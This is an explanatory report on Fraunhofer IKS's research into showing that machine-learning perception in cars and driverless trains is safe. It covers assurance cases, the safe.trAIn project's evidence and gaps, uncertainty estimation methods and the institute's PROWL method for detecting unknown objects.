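# Fraunhofer IKS and safety assurance for AI in safety-critical systems

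## What is Fraunhofer IKS, and what problem does it work on?

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, in Garching near Munich, is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research. It studies how to show that cars, trains, robots and medical devices that rely partly on machine learning are safe. The institute took its present name and direction in December 2019. It uses "cognitive systems" to mean software-intensive machines that imitate abilities such as perception, learning and reasoning.

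An automated car has to brake for pedestrians, so it needs software that finds them in camera images. Nobody can write a full specification for that task, because pedestrians push bicycles, carry umbrellas, dress up for carnival and step out from behind vans. Developers therefore collect images, label the people in them and train a neural network on the result. In *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (2022), Simon Burton, who led safety assurance research at the institute at the time, calls this "data as the specification" and points out that it leaves no explicit definition of safe behaviour. If wheelchair users are rare in the training images, the network may miss one on the road even when the camera and processor work and the code does what the programmers wrote.

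A low confidence score could serve as a warning in such cases, but the score is unreliable. Many networks attach a number between 0 and 1 to each output, but 0.95 does not reliably mean a 95 percent chance of being right. In an example from Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Intelligence Magazine* for 2019/2020, a model that has seen only cats and dogs classifies a jaguar as a pet cat with high confidence, because a jaguar looks much more like a cat than like a dog. On the road, a model could make the same kind of mistake with a person in disguise or in an unusual pose.

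### Failures with no part broken

Car makers already had a safety standard, ISO 26262, when these detectors arrived. It covers functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software parts. The malfunctions can be random hardware errors, such as a chip that wears out, or systematic errors, such as a programming bug. Engineers know roughly how to handle both. They duplicate and monitor the hardware, trace the code back to written requirements, and test it against them.

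None of this reliably catches the missed wheelchair user. No part has malfunctioned, and the code has violated no written requirement. Calling a hole in the training data a "systematic error" would stretch the term, because an error is a departure from a specification, and here the specification is missing. Burton uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a function to do and what they have specified. He traces it to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the growing share of decisions that people leave to it.

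A second standard, ISO 21448, addresses this kind of failure. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Analysts who apply the standard look for triggering conditions, the specific features of a scenario that set off the hazardous behaviour. For the detector, these might be a low sun, a wet road, or a person partly hidden behind a bus shelter.

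Burton's example is the collision in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The automated system failed to detect the pedestrian correctly and avoid the collision, which is a failure of the intended functionality. The safety driver also did not notice that the system was failing. ISO 21448 covers this as indirect misuse, because people who supervise automation tend to become complacent. Burton then traces the causes further back, to the company's weak oversight of its safety driver and the failure to regulate accountability for automated driving, neither of which a better detector would have fixed.

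SOTIF addresses the right problem with the detector, but it does not specify how good a neural network has to be or what evidence would prove it. In 2022 Burton still listed both the criteria for acceptable risk and the safety assurance of machine learning as open research questions. The institute works on roughly these questions.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers can make the problem more manageable by limiting the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. These conditions, such as weather, place and speed, make up its operational design domain (ODD). A shuttle whose ODD is a fenced factory site, in daylight, at no more than 20 kilometres an hour, meets fewer kinds of pedestrian than a taxi in central Munich and can stop sooner. Burton recommends that developers start with a limited scope and widen it in planned steps while watching for early signs of rising risk.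 An ODD can still leave out something that matters, and places change after developers finish collecting data.

Inside the ODD, the developer still has to convince somebody, perhaps a regulator or a customer, that the system is safe. Developers do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rail engineers call it a safety case. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering IESE, explain how it works in an article for KAN, a German commission for occupational safety and standardization. The argument starts from a claim, such as that a product is safe. The claim rests on premises, such as that the electrical hazard is under control. Each premise then becomes a claim with its own premises (the power cable is undamaged, because its insulation is adequate),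 until the argument reaches something that a document or a test result can support. The developers also write down their assumptions, including those about the surroundings and the user. Adler and Kläs recommend the method for new technologies with too little field experience, a description that largely fits machine learning in safety-critical machines.

The top claim for the factory shuttle might be that it poses no unreasonable risk to people on the site. The claims beneath it would be that the training images represent the people who work there, that the detector misses few enough of them at braking distance, and that an independent sensor stops the shuttle if the detector fails. The ODD is context for the whole argument.

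Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a safety claim into sub-claims until each rests on evidence. Rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold the evidence. An unsupported claim is easy to spot because its branch ends without a circle, but it is much harder to notice that a branch is missing or that the test data in a circle no longer match the site.

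Burton treats incomplete arguments and evidence that is invalid or becomes outdated as a separate kind of uncertainty, alongside uncertainty about the specification and about the technology. He also argues that numbers alone are not enough for an assurance case, because engineers are unsure both where to set the target and whether they have met it. The case therefore has to include qualitative reasoning, and a reviewer has to judge how much confidence that reasoning deserves.

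### From ESK to IKS

Before it worked on AI, the institute was Fraunhofer ESK in Munich, which researched embedded systems (the computers inside cars and machines) and communication technology. ESK became IKS on 1 December 2019. According to Fraunhofer's *Reliability of complex intelligent systems*, the institute shifted its research with the new name from classical communication technology towards the reliability of complex, intelligent machines.

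Some of the older work carried over. The institute and the University of Düsseldorf had developed SICS, a platform that runs an industrial controller on almost any device with a JavaScript interpreter. The institute was also working with a partner in the car industry on ways to distribute software functions safely among a vehicle's computers. Mario Trapp, the director, argued in the Fraunhofer IKS magazine that AI needed this experience with dependable architectures. In his view, AI will always be more prone to error than conventional software, so engineers have to make the whole system safe, not just the AI.

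Trapp also saw the drawback of that approach. He remarked that a car parked in a garage tends to be safe but is useless, and that a machine that always assumes the worst case will not be cost-effective. Much of the institute's later research aims to keep machines safe while preserving their usefulness.

Fraunhofer IKS's main applications in 2019 were cars and networked factories. Its *Engineering AI for safe systems* now lists automation, health, mobility, quantum computing and defence.

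Bavaria paid for much of the change. At the opening ceremony in December 2019, the state's economics minister, Hubert Aiwanger, presented €20 million to build up the institute, and the federal government was to add €20 million for a building in Garching (Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Wirtschaftsministerium fördert Aufbau des neuen Fraunhofer-Instituts für Kognitive Systeme*, 2019). The state followed with a second grant of €20.1 million (Fraunhofer IKS, *Bavaria is investing in research on the reliable use of artificial intelligence*). By March 2024, Aiwanger put his ministry's total funding for the building and the institute's development at about €60 million (Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Grundsteinlegung für neues Fraunhofer Institut in Garching*, 2024), which presumably includes the earlier grants.

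The institute had expected to move into its building in 2024, but the foundation stone was laid only on 13 March of that year, and the building officially opened on 13 October 2026. At the opening, the institute showed guests, including the federal research minister Dorothee Bär, demonstrations of dependable AI agents and of the safe detection of people and objects, which matters in factories (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026).

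### Staff, contracts and independence

In 2019 the institute planned to have around 195 full-time employees and roughly 60 research assistants by 2025. Its current profile doesn't show whether it reached those numbers, because it gives headcount and budget only for the whole Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which has 74 institutes, more than 30,000 employees and an annual budget of €3.6 billion. Contract research accounts for €3.2 billion of that budget. Fraunhofer has to win at least two thirds of its contract research funding in competition, from companies and public clients, and base funding from the federal and state governments covers the rest.

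Fraunhofer IKS describes itself as an independent partner to industry. Its clients, not the institute, make the cars and robots, and a company that pays for help with a safety argument hopes the argument will succeed. That interest bears on how to read the institute's results. In 2019 its seven-member advisory board included managers from the car supplier Continental, Audi Electronics Venture and the systems company ESG. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sitemap* also lists a Continental project on autonomous vehicles as a "success story".

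This is normal for applied research, and the institute would have few real systems to study without industrial partners. Still, a published method that outsiders can check deserves more weight than a success story on the institute's own website.

### People and partners

Trapp came from Fraunhofer IESE in Kaiserslautern, where he ran the embedded systems division from 2009 to 2017. He became acting head of ESK in January 2018 and permanent head in May 2019, so he was already in charge when the institute changed direction. Since June 2022 he has also held the chair of Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp* defines resilience as getting the most benefit from a system while keeping it safe in uncertain, unknown and changing contexts. Dynamic risk management, in which a machine assesses risk as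 it runs and adapts its behaviour, builds on the same idea.

Reinhard Stolle, the deputy director, spent 14 years at BMW and then held senior posts at AID, a Volkswagen group company, and at Argo AI, where he was responsible for progress on vehicles that drive without human help under certain conditions. He joined the institute in December 2023 as head of the mobility unit and became deputy director in June 2024, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Dr. Reinhard Stolle*. The institute's mobility projects include KI Absicherung, on AI in cars, and safe.trAIn, on driverless regional trains.

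Burton joined the institute in September 2020 from Bosch, where he had been director of vehicle systems safety. He steered the institute's research on safety assurance, a field he called "safety assurance under uncertainty". He later moved to the University of York, which had created a new chair to link research with industry. He held that chair by 4 July 2024, when the university's *Spotlight profile* (2024) introduced him as Chair of Systems Safety and leader of an ISO project on AI in road vehicles.

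In that interview, Burton divides his research into three questions: how safe is safe enough, how to engineer a system to that level, and how to argue that the system has reached it. He sees this work as part of AI safety. He thinks the risk from runaway superintelligent systems should not be underestimated, but that safe AI also concerns the many ordinary machines that can injure their users or bystanders.

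York was a partner before Burton's move. According to the University of York's *New approach to managing the safety of automated driving systems*, while at the institute he was a fellow of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and wrote a paper with the programme's director, John McDermid, on gaps in the assurance and regulation of automated driving. GSN was developed at York in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, now maintains the notation's standard, and the University of York's *Our team* lists one of the club's directors, Mark Nicholson, among its staff.

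The founding agreement provided for joint professorships with two Munich universities: four with TUM, including Trapp's, and two with Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU). The universities do the basic research, and the institute is supposed to carry the results into industry.

Fraunhofer IKS meets others in its field at two conferences. SAFECOMP, on the safety of computer systems, took place in Munich in 2022, and Safetronic, on the safety of road vehicles, reached its 25th edition in 2026.

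The division of labour is clearest in LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), a project with €3 million over three years from an internal Fraunhofer programme. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021) names IESE, IKS and York as the three partners. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS took on AI-based recognition of the driving situation and runtime monitoring of its uncertainties, and York brought its experience in building a convincing safety case. Passengers in pilot projects had found autonomous vehicles slow and hesitant, so the project's long-term aim was to let such vehicles drive faster by assessing risk more accurately.

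## How does the institute argue that a machine-learning function is safe?

An assurance case for a pedestrian detector starts with the harm the whole car could do, in this case hitting someone, and works down to things engineers can measure. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Benjamin Herd (2023) set out a structure for such arguments, drawn from their own earlier work and that of other groups. They also identify where a sceptical reviewer should challenge them.

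### From a collision to a test result

A safety argument first has to turn the hazard into a requirement on the model. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague because it doesn't specify the distance, reliability or precision. In the talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) offered a more specific requirement, that within any sequence of N images the model detects each pedestrian in the critical range often and accurately enough for the car to avoid a collision. N, the detection rate and the position error still need values, which depend on how fast the car can stop and what its other software does with a detection.

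Burton and Herd treat the requirement as a contract. Let i be an input, such as a camera image, and M(i) the model's output for it. A(i) stands for the assumptions about the input, for example that the image comes from inside the ODD (the conditions the system is designed for) and that the camera works. G(i, M(i)) is the guarantee, for example that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. Ideally, for every input i:

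A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

No realistic model manages that, so the contract becomes a statement about probability:

Pr[ G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ] ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate that still counts as safe. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the ODD.

To argue that the model meets this contract, engineers have to defend five further claims: the requirements are complete, the data is good enough, the design suits the task, the tests show the required performance, and somebody will catch the problems that appear once the car is on the road.

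Neural networks are known to lack robustness, meaning that a small change in an image can change the answer. Developers might counter this by training the network on noisy images, then measuring its detection rate on test images with a stated amount of noise. If the network still fails too often, they can add a check outside it, such as rejecting a detection that jumps further between two frames than a person could move. They then have to show what share of the remaining errors the check catches. If that isn't enough, they negotiate with whoever is building the whole car, perhaps for a second sensor that would justify a looser requirement on the network.

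### Where doubt enters

Testers can't measure the probability in the contract directly, because they have a finite set of images and often can't observe the guarantee itself. They instead measure substitute properties, such as recall (the share of real pedestrians that the model finds), and estimate a failure rate λ from their samples. The argument is that if 1 − λ ≥ AC in the tests, the contract holds on the road. Most of Burton and Herd's analysis concerns how this inference could fail.

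The requirement itself may be wrong, since nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. Yet engineers still need a specification to say when the learned behaviour is safe, a problem Burton called the specification paradox in his talk. They can simplify the requirement by having the detector find every obstacle, human or not, or they can narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

The test data may not match conditions on the road. The simple estimate of λ treats all inputs as equally likely, which they aren't. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at dusk. If one pedestrian in twenty in the test set appears at dusk, the measured miss rate is about 2 percent. On a route where three in ten appear at dusk, the same detector misses almost 7 percent.

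Even with the right data, a metric only estimates a model's performance. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found in experiments that single-number estimates of common metrics tend to be too high. They propose calculating probable bounds instead.

The step from a metric to a claim is the hardest to check. Burton and Herd give the example of a filter that flags out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The filter may do well in a test, but engineers still need to know how often such inputs occur on the road and how many of the model's errors they cause. If most errors have some other cause, even a very good filter barely reduces the risk of a collision.

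Burton and Herd grade these doubts on a four-level scale borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is randomness in the world. The levels above it are, in order, the statistical confidence of a measurement, the completeness of the evidence, and whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. Collecting more test images of the same kind narrows a confidence interval but provides no evidence about a type of pedestrian that nobody photographed. For high confidence, the uncertainty should be mild at all four levels.

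Other researchers have tried to compute a single confidence score for an assurance case, using Bayesian inference and similar methods. Burton and Herd object that the inputs to such a calculation are subjective. Their objection seems right, but their alternative also relies on judgement, and two reviewers could reasonably grade the same claim differently.

### A simple function and a hard one

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (2021), Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues applied machine learning to a safety-relevant chassis control system and built an assurance case for it. The team included four researchers from IKS and three from Porsche. They report that the case was convincing and attribute this to the comparative simplicity of the function.

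The choice of model helped a great deal. The team used a form of generalized learning vector quantization, which stores typical examples and classifies a new input by finding the nearest one. An engineer can inspect the stored examples to see why the model gave an answer, and a small change in a sensor reading usually doesn't change which example is nearest. Burton and Herd also say the team could establish the relevant properties of both the model and its environment with high certainty. On Dow's scale, little uncertainty remained at the upper levels. However, "convincing" is the team's own judgment, and the team included employees of the carmaker.

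Burton and colleagues also discussed the difficulties of using more complex techniques in automated driving. In his 2023 talk, Burton ranked applications by complexity and uncertainty. Simple regression for "virtual sensors", which calculate a quantity instead of measuring it, was near the bottom, and deep neural networks that deal with pedestrians were at the top.

Pedestrian detection was the main use case of KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), an initiative of the German Association of the Automotive Industry with 28 partners and funding from the federal economics ministry. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, the partners split the technical work into detection algorithms, synthetic images for training and testing, a toolkit of safety methods, and an assurance strategy. The institute worked on the strategy, where its task was to help find out whether, and under what conditions,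 the AI could meet the safety requirements, and to state the remaining risks openly where it could not. It also led the work of planning how to evaluate the requirements and the safety argument.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (Burton, Hellert and colleagues, 2022) describes how the evidence for such a detector could fit together. Its authors came from IKS, the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), Continental, Volkswagen and Bosch. They start with a contract like the one above and trace failures back to their causes, from a missed pedestrian to a weakness in the model to a gap in the training data. Four kinds of evidence follow from this chain.

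The most direct evidence is a measured failure rate, but no practical test covers enough situations to show that the function is safe. Engineers therefore also test for particular weaknesses, such as brittleness in rain. They collect evidence that their precautions during development worked and that safeguards in the running car catch the remaining errors. Each kind of evidence makes up for a shortcoming in another. For instance, a low miss rate is stronger evidence if separate tests show that rain doesn't impair the model's performance.

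One example shows how an average can hide a weakness. Analysts plotted the height of each pedestrian in the image against the quality of the detection. As expected, the network generally did better with larger figures, but some large figures still scored badly, and several of those were riding bicycles. This led the analysts to a testable hypothesis that the network was poor at detecting cyclists.

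Burton and colleagues conclude that a convincing safety case can be made for a detector like this if the car's designers plan for the model's weaknesses, the developers determine the remaining failures with enough confidence, and someone settles the criteria for acceptable risk. Those criteria were still open in 2022. The work on pedestrians therefore produced a method for building a safety argument rather than a finished argument like the chassis study's.

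### safe.trAIn: the argument on rails

The institute took part in safe.trAIn, a fuller trial of these ideas on the railway. Siemens led the project, which had 17 partners and ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned. It studied a regional train with no staff on board. Driverless metros already run on closed tracks, but a regional train has to detect people and fallen trees on an open line. The partners drew on results from KI Absicherung.

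Siemens gives safe.trAIn's total budget as about €23 million, while Railway-News' *safe.trAIn Project to Advance Development of AI-Enabled Automated Trains* puts it at €24 million. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* describes roughly €23 million as funding from the federal economics ministry. Siemens led the consortium, so the €23 million is more likely the total budget, of which the public grant would have covered a part.

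The project did have a target for obstacle detection. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025), who work at a Berlin university and a consultancy, report that safe.trAIn considered a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning the system may fail once in every hundred times it is needed. They cite research suggesting that human drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, since a train often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. They conclude that engineers need to reconsider using human drivers as the benchmark.

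To get from that target to the models, the project used a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, which was mainly Siemens's work. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) had four authors from Siemens, two of them also at TUM, and one from IKS. An AI safety concern is a problem specific to AI that may make a system less safe. Engineers list the concerns that apply to their system and break each one down into smaller goals. For each goal, they write a verifiable requirement, which is either met or not, and then choose a metric or a review to check it.

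Schnitzer and colleagues work this through for the track detector, a model that decides for each pixel of a camera image whether it belongs to the track. They measure its performance by intersection over union, the area where the model's answer and the correct answer overlap, divided by the total area that the two cover. A few of their chains look like this:

| AI safety concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
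|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | People label the images accurately | Labelling staff know the guideline | Results of a knowledge test |
| Inaccurate data labels | The effect of wrong labels is known and small | Training on wrong labels changes performance by at most ε₁ | Comparison of two models that differ only in their labels |
| Problems with synthetic data | The model does about equally well on real and synthetic images | The two scores differ by at most ε₂ | Tests on both sets |
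| Lack of robustness | The model copes with bad conditions in the ODD | Performance in each condition i is at least vᵢ | Tests on images altered to imitate the condition |

The first row matters because if one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the model learns from two different definitions of "track". The last row covers conditions such as sensor noise, poor light, dust on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden objects. It leaves out deliberate attacks on the model because the project rated them as very unlikely in its risk analysis. Testing the model cannot confirm that rating, which depends on what attackers will do.

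In the table, ε₁, ε₂ and vᵢ are placeholders. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no general rule exists for setting them, and leave a team of AI, safety and railway experts to choose the values for each application. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can give false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

### What the project could show

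Fraunhofer took part through IKS and IAIS, and led the work on methods for showing that the AI functions are trustworthy. *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, describes example safety cases for two components, the track detector and a component that fuses data. The safety cases are written in GSN, the diagram notation for such arguments. The teams wrote a fact sheet for each metric and attached the metrics to goals in the diagrams. Fraunhofer and the developers then judged whether the metrics had met each goal or could plausibly do so.

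That judgement remained qualitative, because nobody had defined thresholds for the metrics. A reviewer could see that a robustness test belonged under a robustness claim, but not whether the score was high enough to support it. The 1 percent target applies to failures of a whole function, and no one had worked out what it implied for each metric. Weiß and colleagues expect a numerical assessment to become possible once engineers derive thresholds for a real system. They also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough. Existing standards were too abstract to help, and checking the metrics against the GSN argument works only if that argument is already complete.

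In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Zeller and Schnitzer, both of Siemens, go through 22 concerns and name a suitable test, review or process for 17 of them. They set aside concept drift, a change in what the model is supposed to recognise, as irrelevant, arguing that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the other four.

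The project left four problems unresolved, for different reasons. Researchers can measure the gap between synthetic and real images, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that convincingly shows that it is harmless. To handle corner cases, engineers would need a method of finding rare situations inside the ODD and a reliable detector for scenes that the training data did not cover. The project did not address uncertainty, meaning how far to trust a given output. The literature contains methods for handling data drift, the gradual change in the scenes a train encounters, but the partners had not applied them to this train.

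Three of the four, all except synthetic data, need some kind of monitoring while the train runs. Thomas and Conrad list monitoring during operation as one of the five pillars of the project's safety argument, along with tailored development processes, unconventional redundancy, an understanding of why the functions behave as they do, and testing with real and simulated data. But monitoring had the least evidence behind it. Fraunhofer developed PROWL, a method for spotting unfamiliar objects, and tried it on rail images, but had to insert most of the unfamiliar objects artificially.

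### One detector under inspection

The final report also gives results for a development version of the project's person detector. The model was a Panoptic FCN, a neural network that divides an image into objects and background. The test images came from RailSem19, a public collection of rail scenes, and the analysts concentrated on images with people. Recordings from the project's own test site could not replace these images because they showed only two people.

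Fraunhofer examined the detector in two ways, one of which was an automatic search for groups of people it detects poorly. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, tagged each pedestrian by features such as age and clothing. An algorithm then looked for combinations of features with unusually poor detection and picked out the five weakest groups. On real images, CLIP did fairly well on age and gender but poorly on accessories, posture and the finer details of clothing, so the search could report false weaknesses or miss real ones.

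For the other examination, analysts used ScrutinAI, a visual analysis tool from IAIS, to filter the test results and look at individual images. The detector found 849 of 4,995 pedestrians, or about 17 percent. It also raised 69 false alarms, which gives a precision (the share of its detections that were correct) of 92.4 percent.

The 17 percent does not measure safety, because the 4,995 include distant people who fill only a few pixels and others who stand nowhere near the track. The analysts provisionally assumed that the detector should not miss a person 36 pixels tall but could ignore anyone under 30 pixels. The 17 percent also cannot be compared with the 1 percent target, because the detector on an approaching train gets many chances to detect the same person.

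But size does not explain all the misses. In some images the detector found one person and missed another right next to them. It missed several people in crowded streets, and in some scenes it found nobody. Some of the false alarms came from railway equipment, and others arose only because the model's boxes differed in style from the boxes in the labels.

Weiß and colleagues turn such an inspection into a metric for the safety case. The score is the number of hours analysts spent searching divided by the number they were expected to need, and it drops to zero as soon as they find an unacceptable weakness, as it did for this detector. The score is a crude measure of safety, since a high value could also mean that the analysts searched for a long time in the wrong places. The inspection was more useful as feedback. It gave the developers a set of borderline cases for the next version, and the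 analysts suggested that the safety engineers consider removing inner-city areas from the ODD.

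## How can a system stay safe when its model is wrong?

The next version of the safe.trAIn person detector will probably find more people than the version the analysts inspected, but it will still miss some, and the train must stay safe when it does. This is easier if an onboard system can detect doubtful outputs, a problem the project left open.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a grey shape at dusk could be a person or a post, and collecting more images that are just as dark won't help the model tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and it is greatest where the model had no training data. A wheelchair user can cause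 it even in bright daylight, and more training images of wheelchair users would reduce it.

A network's usual confidence score mixes the two. To separate them, developers can compare several answers to the same image. For a deep ensemble, they train a handful of networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software runs the image through it many times, switching off a different random part each time. In both cases, developers average the scores and look at how much they vary.

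Suppose the average score for "person" is 0.5 in two images. For the shape at dusk, every network gives 0.5. For the wheelchair user, half the networks give 0.99 and the other half 0.01. A standard formula splits the total uncertainty, using entropy H, which measures how undecided a probability is:

H(average score) = average of the networks' own H + disagreement

The left side is 1 bit for both images. In the dusk image, all of it comes from each network's own uncertainty, so the noise is in the data. For the wheelchair user, disagreement between the networks accounts for about 0.92 bits, which suggests that the training data did not constrain them to one answer. The method can fail, though, because networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake and so hardly disagree.

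### The 2020 benchmark

Many earlier comparisons of these methods looked at whether a network's confidence matches its average accuracy. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), wanted a measure closer to safety. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a static object but has low confidence, the car can still switch to a fallback. With high confidence, the same mistake could kill someone. The team therefore set a confidence threshold and counted two outcomes:

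- The remaining error rate is the share of all images on which the network is confident and wrong.
- The remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is confident and right.

Both are necessary, since a network that is never confident has a remaining error rate of zero and is useless.

The team compared five methods on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like trucks and dogs. Ensembles did best on all three. On CIFAR-10, a suitable threshold cut the remaining error rate from almost 12 percent to 2 percent, but it also lowered the remaining accuracy rate to 75 percent. The system would use its fallback for about 23 of every 100 images, of which the network had got roughly 10 wrong and 13 right. An unnecessary fallback on 13 percent of all inputs would be hard to accept in a car.

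Computing time is another problem, because the computers in cars and trains have to answer in real time. The ensemble worked best with seven networks and dropout with 100 passes, although 10 to 20 passes already worked well. A third method, learned confidence, needs only one pass, because the network has an extra output trained to predict whether its answer is right. This method came second on CIFAR-10 but often gave low confidence to correct answers.

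Some results depended heavily on the network. With the larger of the two networks tested, dropout produced almost no spread to measure. The plain confidence score did surprisingly well on traffic signs, which Henne and colleagues attribute to the small network used for that task. It is therefore risky to apply the ranking to a modern detector, which is much larger and has to locate objects as well as classify them.

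### Objects nobody listed

In that benchmark, every test image belonged to a class the network knew. An out-of-distribution (OOD) object, unlike anything in the training data or the ODD, is harder to handle because none of the network's classes is correct, so the network should always report high uncertainty. *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on such objects. The methods detected some of them with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but the paper concluded that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough.

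*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a likely reason, which could also explain why a model mistook the jaguar for a pet cat. Training a model only to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. An ensemble of such models could easily have the same problem.

*Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025, describes the institute's later method, PROWL. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on 142 million unlabeled images, rather than a network trained for the task. DINOv2 turns each part of an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector.

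Engineers first list the object classes they expect in the ODD, such as "rail", "platform" and "person", and outline an object of each class in a few example images. In safe.trAIn they used 5 to 10 images per class. The team's road tests suggest that 5 images work well and that gains level off from about 15. PROWL averages the feature vectors inside each outline to form a prototype for the class.

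When a new camera image arrives, PROWL compares the feature vector z at each point with every prototype p by cosine similarity:

cos(z, p) = z · p / (|z| |p|)

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each pixel gets the class of its most similar prototype. PROWL then rescales these highest similarities to run from 0 to 1, subtracts them from 1, and marks a pixel as unknown if the result exceeds a threshold, by default 0.55. If the rescaling happens separately for each image, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel always scores 1, so this step would mark at least one pixel as unknown even in an ordinary scene.

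The last step removes much of that noise. A second network, CutLER, outlines anything that looks like a separate object. If most of the pixels inside an outline are unknown, PROWL marks the whole object as unknown. It ignores stray unknown pixels elsewhere, so it also misses any unknown object that CutLER fails to outline.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested PROWL on three sets of road images and compared it with Maskomaly, a method that uses a network trained on labelled street scenes. In each cell below, the first number measures how well the method ranks unknown pixels above familiar ones (100 is perfect). The second is the percentage of familiar pixels it wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch about 95 percent of the unknown ones.

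| Test images | PROWL, pixels only | PROWL with object outlines | Maskomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly: mostly large, unusual objects | 45.98 / 26.58 | 75.25 / 1.75 | 70.9 / 11.9 |
| Fishyscapes Static: objects pasted into street scenes | 61.08 / 20.28 | 70.27 / 8.21 | 69.5 / 14.4 |
| RoadObstacle: small objects on the road | 11.10 / 46.97 | 73.53 / 5.58 | 0.96 / 92.10 |

The outlines matter most for small objects. The comparison with Maskomaly is weaker evidence, because Maskomaly's RoadObstacle scores come from the institute's own run of the software, and some other trained methods beat PROWL on the first two sets. PROWL was also scored on images with public labels, not on the hidden test set used for the official ranking of the RoadAnomaly and RoadObstacle benchmark. False alarms are counted in pixels, so an engineer can't tell from the scores how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

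The team had no public railway images with real unknown objects, so it used an image generator to insert some into ordinary rail scenes. With outlines, the area PROWL marked had an intersection over union of 83 percent with the inserted objects, compared with 8 percent without outlines. Much of the difference came from trees and buildings, which were not on the list of six expected classes. The high score should be treated with some caution because generated objects may stand out more than real ones, and another AI model drew the "correct" outlines.

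Results for the project's own test track were only qualitative, and they also used generated images. PROWL flagged a car and a shopping trolley on the track, and a small signal between the two tracks. Weiß and colleagues count the signal as a correct detection because it wasn't on the list. But a train in service can't stop for every unlisted signal, so another part of the system has to work out whether the unfamiliar objects PROWL detects are dangerous.

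### Making the box bigger

A detector can also find a person but draw the box in slightly the wrong place. If the person's arm is outside the box, the software that plans the car's path may treat that space as free. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) therefore calls a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. Intersection over union is a poor test of this, because a box that cuts off an arm can score above 0.5, while a much larger box that covers the whole person can score below 0.5.

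Their remedy is to enlarge every box after the network has drawn it. They measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to cover its label, and keep the largest values for width and height. In their example, one box has to be 1.9 times as wide, and another 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. From then on, the software makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

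They also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to try to prove that this protects pedestrians. They started with two premises, that the enlarged boxes cover all the labels in the training data and that the detector behaves the same way in the ODD as on that data. The proof failed until they added two more, that the labels cover the people and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. This is a good argument for formal checks of an assurance case, since a reviewer could easily have accepted the original version. It also shows why a confidence score for the case can mislead, since someone fully confident in the first two premises might have calculated full confidence in a conclusion that didn't follow.

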